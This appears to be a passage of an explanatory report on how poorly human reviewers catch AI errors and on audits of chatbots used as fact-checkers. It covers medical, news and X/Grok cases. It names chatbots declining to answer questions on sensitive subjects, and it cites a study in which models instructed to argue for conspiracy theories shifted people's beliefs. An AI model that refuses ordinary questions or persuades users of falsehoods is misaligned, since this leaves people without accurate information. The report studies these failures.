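Most plans for using an unreliable model include a "human in the loop", a person who checks its output before anyone acts on it. To test this safeguard, researchers show people output that is sometimes wrong and count how often they notice. In several such experiments, people missed most of the errors.

### Headlines with a ChatGPT verdict

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ChatGPT's verdicts help people judge political news. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and recruited 2,159 Americans, who all saw the same 40 headlines. About half judged whether each headline was accurate, and the rest decided whether they would share it. Within each half, one group saw only the headlines, a second saw a ChatGPT check below every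 headline, a third could click to see the check, and a fourth saw checks by people.

The ChatGPT of early 2023, which ran on GPT-3.5, recognised most of the false headlines but could rarely confirm the true ones.

| Headlines | ChatGPT called them true | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT called them false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Compulsory ChatGPT checks lowered it by 4.5 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance, and optional checks made almost no difference. Human checks raised it by 18 points.

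Nearly all the benefit of the human checks came from a rise of about 16 points in belief in true headlines. ChatGPT confirmed only three of those headlines, so it could do little to increase belief in them. The comparison also favoured the human checks because they gave a clear, correct verdict on every headline and commented on the publisher's reliability. The researchers added the human-check group a year after the others, at reviewers' request, so they did not randomly assign people between that group and the control group.

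ChatGPT's mistakes did affect people. Belief in the four true headlines that it labeled false fell by 12.8 points. Belief in the two false headlines on which it was unsure rose by 9.1 points, and willingness to share them rose by 9.8. A typical unsure reply was that the claim was possible but the model had no information about it. Some readers may have taken the first part as mild support. Two headlines are weak evidence, but they suggest that an abstention, which many benchmarks don't penalize, can still make people more likely to believe a false claim.

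In the optional group, when ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, people who opened the check were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't. Participants chose which checks to open, so this doesn't show that reading a check caused the belief. DeVerna and colleagues suspect that many had already made up their minds.

### Explanations that were convincing and wrong

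Si, Goyal and colleagues gave 80 online workers a harder task (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 2023). Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true, that other people had written from Wikipedia to be as deceptive as possible. Depending on their group, workers saw the claims alone or with one of four kinds of help. The table gives the share of correct judgments, split by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation gave the right verdict.

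| What people saw | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Across all claims, people with explanations were right 74% of the time and people with passages 73%. The explanations took one minute per claim to use, compared with two and a half for the passages. But on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people with explanations did worse than people with no help.

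The workers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they did not suspect the wrong ones. Those who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT labeled as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave Osterville, Massachusetts, as the place of death and the Bronx as the place of burial. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so their remaining errors may be harder for readers to spot.

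Both experiments used GPT-3.5, and a current model with web search would leave far fewer true headlines unconfirmed. But a better model can still persuade people of something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with one of several more recent models. The researchers had told the model to argue either for or against the theory. The conversations shifted belief substantially in both directions. When the model argued for the conspiracy, people rated it as more informative and came away trusting AI more. Deliberate deception is different from hallucination, but these ratings show that feeling well informed is a poor test of accuracy. Later corrections reversed the effect, so correcting errors can help even after people have read them.

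### Doctors who review drafts or receive faulty advice

Automation bias in medicine is older than language models. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease care, cites a study of automated heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. The mistake led to unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested the same weakness in a newer task, replying to patients' messages. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained a serious planted error. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. At least 65%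 of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty draft unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% of the doctors trusted the tool's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe.

The blood clot and diabetic emergency cases involved no invented facts. Every sentence of general advice about stomach viruses can be accurate, but the advice was wrong for this child, and only five of the 20 doctors noticed. A reviewer who checks a draft for false statements can miss such an omission, as an automatic verifier does, because every statement in the draft may be true.

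Wrong AI suggestions mislead even experienced radiologists, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

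*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run by researchers in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

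Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which advice each doctor had received. Doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice was faulty in half of their cases averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The loss on the faulty cases alone was probably about twice as large. But the comparison group had good advice instead of none, so part of the gap comes from the benefit of good advice, and the trial can't show whether faulty advice is worse than no advice.

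Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, compared consultations in which doctors could see an AI assistant's suggested diagnoses with consultations in which they could not. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, and the assistant generated suggestions in all of them. When the assistant was wrong and the doctor could see its suggestion, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the mistake 55.8% of the time. When the doctor could not see it, the match was still 38.8%, because difficult cases mislead doctors and models alike. The 17-point difference is therefore a better estimate of automation bias than the 55.8% figure, though with so few cases it could be due to chance. Biro's simulation had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies,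 so some of its doctors might have missed the diabetic emergency even without a draft.

### Good advice that doctors did not take

Experiments with planted errors measure how often reviewers accept wrong output, while trials that leave the model's output unaltered also count correct suggestions that people reject. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists. Those in the AI group wrote their own diagnoses, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise. The right diagnosis was among their top three in 25.4% of cases before the suggestion and 57.5% after, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI.

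GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the doctor accepted the correction in only 85 of them. NOHARM's physicians also left out many of the model's sound recommendations. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong, but this is weaker evidence that doctors resist bad suggestions than it appears, because the 69 seem to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right.

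The form of the model's advice also affects diagnostic accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Only the step-by-step reasoning clearly raised accuracy, by 12.2 percentage points over working alone.

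The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors, but their figures only partly support this. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the plain answer. The reasoning did better than the plain answer mainly because radiologists accepted correct advice more often when they saw the reasoning. The ranked list did much worse. When its first item was wrong, radiologists still adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases. GPT-4 also made errors on partly different cases in each format. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

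### Patients who consulted a capable model

Members of the public have less knowledge to check a model's answers against. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical situations, such as a student's sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

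When given the full text of each situation, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action just as often and named relevant conditions significantly more often.

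The loss occurred in two stages. In the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model, because users often left out important facts. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opening messages were incomplete, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. The second loss was larger. In about half of the conversations where the model suggested a relevant condition, the user's final answer did not include one. The models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were relevant, which is only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

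Some of the models' advice was wrong. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and one got advice to lie down in a dark room while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care. But hallucination was not the main obstacle in this experiment. Even if a model had never stated a falsehood, it would have lacked the symptoms that users left out, and users would still have had to choose among its suggestions.

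The models date from 2024, and the participants were healthy people who were not describing symptoms of their own. Newer models may do better, particularly if they ask for missing information, but benchmarks are unlikely to show whether they do. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, the relevant conditions appeared in 60.7% of answers, and the simulated results did not predict which situations real people would find hard.

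### Training, warnings and displayed uncertainty

The doctors in the Pakistani trial had trained for 20 hours and still lost accuracy to faulty advice. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much worse they would have done without training. Training may do more to help doctors use good advice than to protect them from bad advice. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), access to GPT-4 raised American doctors' scores by only two points, which could be chance. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 60 doctors, all trained in AI. Those with a model scored 71.4% and those without one 42.6%, according to Bentegeac and colleagues. The two trials involved different doctors in different countries, so training is only one possible reason for the contrast.

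A display that marks doubtful advice has better experimental support. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one with 72 doctors trained in AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, and the advice on three of them contained planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than those of the other doctors, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

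The ratings averaged the verdicts of three models from different families, adding a verification layer but leaving the decision to the doctor. The display should work well on planted errors, because the researchers added them by hand and another model has no particular reason to share them. A misconception common to all the models would get a green light, and the doctor might then check less carefully than without the display. The trial also combined a general warning with a rating for each case, so it doesn't show which of the two helped.

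Si and colleagues tried a different remedy, showing people ChatGPT's arguments both for and against each claim. This raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where it was right. At those rates, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the model's verdicts are right less than 60% of the time, and ChatGPT's were right 78% of the time. One problem was that ChatGPT could invent support for the wrong side. Asked to defend a false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in wins among baseball managers, it said he did, although he ranked fifth.

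### How much a reviewer adds

The experiments differ in ways that affect how many errors people catch.

| Experiment | Participants | Origin of the errors | Share of outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeVerna and colleagues | 2,159 US adults | The model's own | 10%, with another 38% unsure |
| Si and colleagues | 80 online workers | The model's own | 22% |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care doctors | Planted | 22% |
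| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Planted | 24% |
| Pakistani trial of faulty advice | 44 doctors | Planted | 50% for half the doctors |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | The model's own | 20% to 35% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 97 doctors | The model's own | 23% |

These error rates are far higher than in consultation summaries, where Asgari and colleagues found errors in 1.47% of sentences. People tend to relax when a machine is nearly always right, and Biro's team suspected that the 14 correct drafts had made the doctors less watchful. Reviewers in a clinic, where errors are rarer, may therefore catch a smaller share of them, although they may also take more care with real patients. They may also have less time. The Pakistani doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, and Si's workers and Spitzer's radiologists had no upper limit, whereas a doctor with a full inbox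 might spend a minute or two on each message.

The formula for retrieval's effect on accuracy, (1 − *k*)*r* − *ks*, also gives the effect of having a person review the model's answers. The workers in Si's study corrected 35% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts (*r*) and rejected 13% of its right ones (*s*). Because ChatGPT was right 78% of the time (*k*), they lost slightly more correct verdicts than they gained, and their accuracy was 74%, below the 78% they would have reached by accepting every verdict. If the model were right 95% of the time, a reviewer who corrected 35% of its errors would improve on its accuracy only if they rejected fewer than 2% of its correct answers.

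Doctors have an advantage that those workers lacked, because they can examine the patient and may know things that are not in the record. For instance, they could recognise that a summary describes the wrong person, an error that every model given the same file would miss. But a hospital can't assume that they will. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 drafted messages contain a dangerous error and that reviewers catch 35% of them, the highest rate at which Biro's doctors caught any one error. Doctors would still approve 65 dangerous messages that then go to patients.

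Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that asking doctors for their own diagnosis before they see the model's may protect their correct answers. But it may also make the model's suggestions less helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a view but hardly helped those who had, and the kidney doctors ignored about half of the corrections they needed. Working through each case first also takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

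## Audits of chatbots used as fact-checkers

Auditors question chatbots that the public already uses and compare the answers with what journalists or fact-checkers have established. Audits are closer to everyday use than fixed benchmarks, because the claims are often only days old and most of the chatbots can search the web. Published failure rates range from about 5% to 90%, mostly because auditors ask different questions and count different things as failures.

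### Full Fact's list of 39 errors

In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about claims that its reporters were checking. A reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models shortly before the fact-check was published, then again afterwards. In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors, 33 of them in answers given before publication.

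Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. Each error is also a list entry that can cover several models. For example, four of the five models said that footage of a September 2025 march showed a march in May 2026, which counts as one error.

Comparisons between the models are safer, because Full Fact put its questions to all of them. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 entries from before publication, and ChatGPT in nine. At least one Gemini model appears in 21, but three Gemini models answered each question, so an error from at least one of them was more likely.

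Images and video account for 32 of the 39 errors. Before publication there were 27 such entries. In 14 of them, a model accepted a fake or edited picture or video as real. In ten, it tied a picture or clip to the wrong event. For example, two models described Spanish football fans as a protest in Albania. In two more, ChatGPT mistook fiction (a video game and an Egyptian television series) for news footage. In the last, a model dismissed genuine footage as AI-generated. The most common failure was therefore accepting something another person had fabricated. A model could fail this test without inventing anything itself, although invented details such as "Corkidi Street" made some answers more convincing.

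The high share of images partly reflects what spreads online and what Full Fact chooses to check. The method may also have contributed, because according to OpenAI the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. A model that cannot open a post can judge little except the words around it. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how well these models analyse images that users upload.

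Many answers improved after Full Fact published its fact-checks. Every model that had been wrong about the fake picture of a Ryanair window corrected its answer, and Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they debunked an AI-generated image of burning ambulances. But Full Fact still recorded six errors. Five repeated earlier mistakes, including those of two Gemini models that still treated a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. In the sixth, which was new, Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani but then claimed that he was not the mayor of New York.

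Besides objecting to the developer access and the old models, Google said that it had retested the same claims on the Gemini website and that the answers "consistently debunked" them. The company ran this retest after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact-checks were already public. The retest shows that the consumer product could find a published correction, which is useful to people who encounter an old rumour, but not what Gemini would have told users before the fact-checks were published.

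### The same questions every day

Full Fact's later benchmark, which it reported in autumn 2026, tests more ordinary questions. Every day for ten weeks, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. They scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

The results were better than the trial would suggest. Full Fact found that the models answered many questions accurately and that none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. The recurring faults were outdated figures and policies, missing caveats about the different parts of the United Kingdom, and inconsistent attribution of sources. In one case, a model abandoned a coherent answer.

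Asking a chatbot the same questions every day can catch intermittent errors. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly one day in seven, an auditor who asks once has an 86% chance of missing the error. However, the benchmark used only 22 questions over its ten weeks, so it is better evidence of how stable a chatbot's answers are than of how many subjects it handles well.

### False stories from three governments

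Huo describes a test by NewsGuard and NPR, an American public broadcaster, that used deliberately spread falsehoods. In mid-July 2026, the two organisations took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had pushed since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One asked neutrally whether the event had happened. The other assumed that it had, such as by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NewsGuard put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, for 180 answers in total.

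NPR's staff checked whether each response opened with a correct answer or a challenge to the false premise, accurately analysed the premise or its sources at any point, and reached the right conclusion. They classed a response that met all three criteria as a debunk, one that met none as a complete fail, and any other as muddled. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise about the monastery.

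One question was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published such a story. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, it added that it could find no official confirmation. Even with an accurate warning, an answer like this can mislead anyone who reads only the first few lines.

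The comparison with search engines used a lower standard. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass, though a reader would still have had to find and open it. An AI answer failed only if it did not challenge the story at all. By this standard, the chatbots did better than the search engines, and the AI summaries did worse. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of those for which they appeared.

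Google objected that many of the "failed" responses had offered useful context and links, and that questions like these are rare. The first objection has some force against the muddled category, but less against the comparison with search engines, because that comparison excluded any answer that challenged the story. The rarity of such questions matters for estimating how often an average user reads something false, but it matters less for people who use a chatbot as a fact-checker, because they ask about exactly such stories.

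The test was small, in English, and limited to state propaganda. A single story made up almost 7% of the questions. Morgan Wack told NPR that he had found a similar range of failure rates in his own audits using similar claims, which makes it less likely that the result was due to the choice of these 15 stories.

### What NewsGuard counts

NewsGuard has the longest series of audits. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, each edition tests chatbots on ten false claims from NewsGuard's catalogue, using three kinds of prompt. One is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one comes from a "malign actor" who wants help spreading it. An analyst marks each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim and merely advises caution counts as misinformation.

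NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated falsehoods 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of non-responses fell from 31% to zero. In an earlier Reuters Institute test, *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, Gemini often declined to answer questions before Britain's 2024 election.

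| Edition | Repeated the falsehood | Declined | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edition, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard originally led with a "fail rate" that combined non-responses and repeated falsehoods. That rate fell from 49% to 35%, an improvement NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges in its press release. The headline about a doubling is based only on repeated falsehoods. Both measures are accurate, since the share of debunks rose by 14 points and the share of repeated falsehoods rose by 17.

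Whether users were better off a year later depends on how harmful a repeated falsehood is. Suppose a debunk scores 1 point, a non-response scores 0 and a repeated falsehood scores −L. The average score was then 0.51 − 0.18L in August 2024 and 0.65 − 0.35L a year later, so the later chatbots did worse if L is above about 0.8. Most people would probably say that misleading a reader does at least as much harm as a debunk does good, so the chatbots seem to have become slightly worse overall, but by much less than a doubling of false answers suggests.

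The size of the rise also depends on the starting month. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* reports that 90 of 300 answers (30%) in the first edition contained misinformation, which makes the rise to August 2025 five percentage points. The rate can also change a lot in a month, because each edition tests all the chatbots on the same ten claims. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that the fail rate fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July. The chatbots are very unlikely to have improved that much in four weeks, so July's claims were probably easier.

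Averages also hide large differences between products. The Decoder reports that in August 2025, Claude repeated falsehoods in 10% of its answers, Gemini in 17%, and the chatbot from Inflection, a smaller company, in 57%. NewsGuard's average counts each chatbot equally, regardless of how many people use it.

Later figures do not continue the earlier series. In January 2026, eleven chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The August 2026 audit used only pro-China falsehoods. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk them 24% of the time and seven Chinese ones 53%. Non-responses count as failures, and Lin and Blachez attribute the gap mainly to Chinese chatbots declining to discuss subjects their government considers sensitive.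 Because the 53% largely reflects non-responses, it is not evidence that Chinese models hallucinate more.

The malign prompts test whether a chatbot will help a propagandist. That matters to a platform, but it is weak evidence of how well the chatbot serves a reader who wants to know whether a rumour is true. NewsGuard defends these prompts in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* by pointing out that propagandists do use chatbots this way. That justifies running the test, but separate rates for the three kinds of prompt would be more useful than a combined one. The NPR test left out the malign prompts, which may partly explain its better results.

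NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject. It supplies data for training AI models and restricting their output, and it sells AI companies custom tests based on methods like those of its public audits. High failure rates in those audits help advertise both the data and the tests. However, the company also publishes improvements, such as the one in July 2025, and NPR's staff did their own coding in the joint test.

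### Journalists judge answers about the news

The largest audit by journalists covered current affairs in general rather than known falsehoods. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised it in 2025 with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. They put a common set of 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact, and checked whether the assistants had wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcasters.

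EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 45% of the assistants' answers had at least one significant problem, but only 20% had a significant problem with accuracy. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included missing links and links that did not support the text. Gemini had a significant problem of some kind in 76% of its answers, compared with an average of about 34% for the other three assistants. It had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers.

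In one answer about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini cited a satirical Radio France segment as if it were a news report, linked to a British newspaper's video rather than to the segment, and altered the quotation. Missing context was a significant problem in 14% of answers. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes the same weakness in other audits, where chatbots got facts right but failed on context in ways that subtly legitimised conspiracy theories.

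The journalists' ratings require judgment, and the broadcasters have a stake in the outcome, since they argue in the same document that AI assistants divert their audiences. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its first study to 37% in the second. After the 2025 study, the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but in July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures describe assistants that are now more than a year old.

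Forum AI's study of May 2026 covered newer products and was more critical. Its researchers put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% of them contained at least one factual error. The 90% figure depends heavily on what Forum AI considers a biased answer or a poor source. The 36% figure is closer to a hallucination rate, but it is a share of whole answers, so a long answer with one small mistake counts as much as one with many.

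A still larger audit produced a far lower error rate. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes 151,872 answers that seven AI products gave to American voters' questions. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), a machine-written digest of press coverage, the error rate was 5.1% overall and 13.9% for questions about how to vote. The overall rate understates the risk on how-to-vote questions, where errors do the most harm because a voter given the wrong deadline may miss the chance to vote.

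### Chatbots and notes on X

On X, people fact-check posts by mentioning the chatbot Grok in a reply and asking whether the post is true. Grok answers publicly in the thread, so a mistake can reach everyone who reads it, not just one person as in a private conversation.

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a rumour spread that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. The evidence was a screenshot from a flight-tracking website. Talbot and Olson (2025) report in *AI False Claims Monitor* that the X accounts of Grok and Perplexity confirmed the story. Grok's reply called the landing "a secretive operation, likely involving military equipment or sanctioned goods". Six days after the rumour began, NewsGuard asked eleven chatbots a neutral question about it, and six repeated the rumour as fact.

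The chatbots did not invent the story, which *The Telegraph* and an Australian news site had carried, so a search would have returned outlets that are usually reliable. NewsGuard's staff checked the story by looking up the flight numbers and asking the tracking company, which confirmed that no plane from the airline had entered Iranian airspace. Retrieval could not supply this evidence until somebody had gathered and published it. The same limit applies to most breaking news, where first reports are often wrong and corrections do not yet exist.

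Grok has also cast doubt on true information. According to Full Fact, it misidentified a video of a crowd at a 2025 rally, shared by the London police, as footage from an anti-lockdown protest in 2020. Such an error can do more damage than a refusal to answer, because it gives people a reason to reject an accurate source.

In July 2025, X also began a pilot that lets AI programs write Community Notes, the short corrections that appear beneath misleading posts. A note becomes visible only if enough human raters find it helpful, including people who have usually disagreed in their past ratings. This gives raters a chance to reject a wrong draft before most users see it.

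But agreement among raters doesn't show that a note is accurate. A well-written but false note with a plausible link could persuade people on both sides, as ChatGPT's wrong explanations persuaded the workers in Si's experiment. Programs can also write notes much faster than volunteers can examine them. If raters have less time for each note, more errors may get through, or good notes may wait longer while the post spreads. None of the audits above tested AI-written notes, so their error rates can't be used to estimate how often either happens.

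### What fact-checkers let models do

Fact-checking organisations mostly use models for narrower tasks than judging whether claims are true. Full Fact's software searches news and social media for statements worth checking and for repeats of claims its staff have already examined. AI4Trust similarly searches for signs of disinformation. In these tasks, the model lists candidates and a journalist decides. A bad suggestion wastes a few minutes of the journalist's time, and a missed claim leaves the newsroom no worse off than before, provided its staff keep looking for claims themselves.

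Chatbots can also help find evidence. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy at the University of Washington, told Huo that he now prefers to start with AI tools when looking for sources outside his field. In one case, a chatbot found and summarised the only article debunking a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. He also recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again after its first answer, which he says usually improves the answer. His advice is based on experience, not a controlled comparison, and assumes that users will open the sources.

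Dubawa's bot comes closest to an automatic fact-checker because it answers the public directly. It passes claims without good coverage to journalists, which is sensible because the chatbots in these audits did worst on such claims. That approach depends on having journalists with time to investigate, and Grok has no newsroom to pass claims to.

### Why the audits disagree

The table brings together the main results. For each audit, it gives what the questions covered and what the auditors counted as a failure.

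| Audit | Questions | Failure means | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huo, July 2026 | False stories from three governments | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Ten false claims, with some malicious prompts | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| Lin and Blachez, Western chatbots | Pro-China falsehoods | Repeating the claim or declining | 24% |
| EBU, 2025 | General news | A significant problem of any kind | 45% |
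| EBU, 2025 | General news | A significant problem with accuracy | 20% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Elections | Faulty accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Gardner, October 2026 | American voters' questions | A wrong or outdated answer | About 5% |

Two of the audits appear twice, and in both the rate falls by more than half when only factual errors are counted. Differences in how errors are defined therefore explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it, since 36% and 5% are both error rates for answers about elections.

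How a question is asked can matter even more. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) varied this in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* while testing the same chatbots. Over two weeks in February 2026, they gave six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports in six languages. Four of the chatbots got more than 90% right on events only hours old, which shows that recent news is not always a weak point when a reliable article already exists.

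When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points on average. Adding a false detail to the question lowered accuracy far more. Four chatbots that scored between 88% and 96% on questions without a false detail scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on questions with one. People who ask about a rumour often have a detail wrong, so the scores on questions with a false detail may be closer to what a fact-checking tool would achieve.

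A chatbot could flag the false detail and still answer incorrectly. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, while Grok flagged 59% and answered 70% correctly, apparently because its search often found the facts anyway. An audit that gives credit for explicitly challenging the premise, as NPR's does, would rank these two differently from one that scores the final answer.

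Grok did well here but appears most often in Full Fact's list. The two audits tested different abilities. Suzgun and colleagues asked for details from written BBC reports, and 28.5% of Grok's responses cited the BBC, while Claude and GPT-5 almost never did. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) points out that the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site, which put chatbots that respect the restrictions at a disadvantage. Full Fact asked mostly about pictures and video that no reliable article had yet covered.

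Accuracy also varied by language, averaging 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other five languages. The chatbots could read Hindi, but their searches often returned English pages with different figures. One chatbot gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 10%, in line with an English-language industry site, but the figure in the BBC's Hindi report was 7%. Across all languages, more than 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot failed to find a relevant page or relied on a related but different one, so most wrong answers began with the search rather than with an invention by the model.

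Timing affects every audit of live products. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, and if a company repeats the test later, its chatbot benefits from new articles and updates. After NPR shared failed questions with Microsoft, the company's search engine stopped producing summaries for them. That removed those errors, but retesting the same questions could no longer show whether the system had improved on similar ones.

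The audits built on known falsehoods hardly measure how often chatbots call true claims false. Every story in the NPR test and every claim in NewsGuard's catalogue is false, so a program that called everything false would beat every chatbot tested. The early ChatGPT in the headline experiment by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, which could rarely confirm a true headline, would also have looked excellent. To learn how a chatbot would perform on a platform where most posts are true, auditors would need to include surprising but accurate claims and report how many it rejected.

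## Studies of medical AI in use

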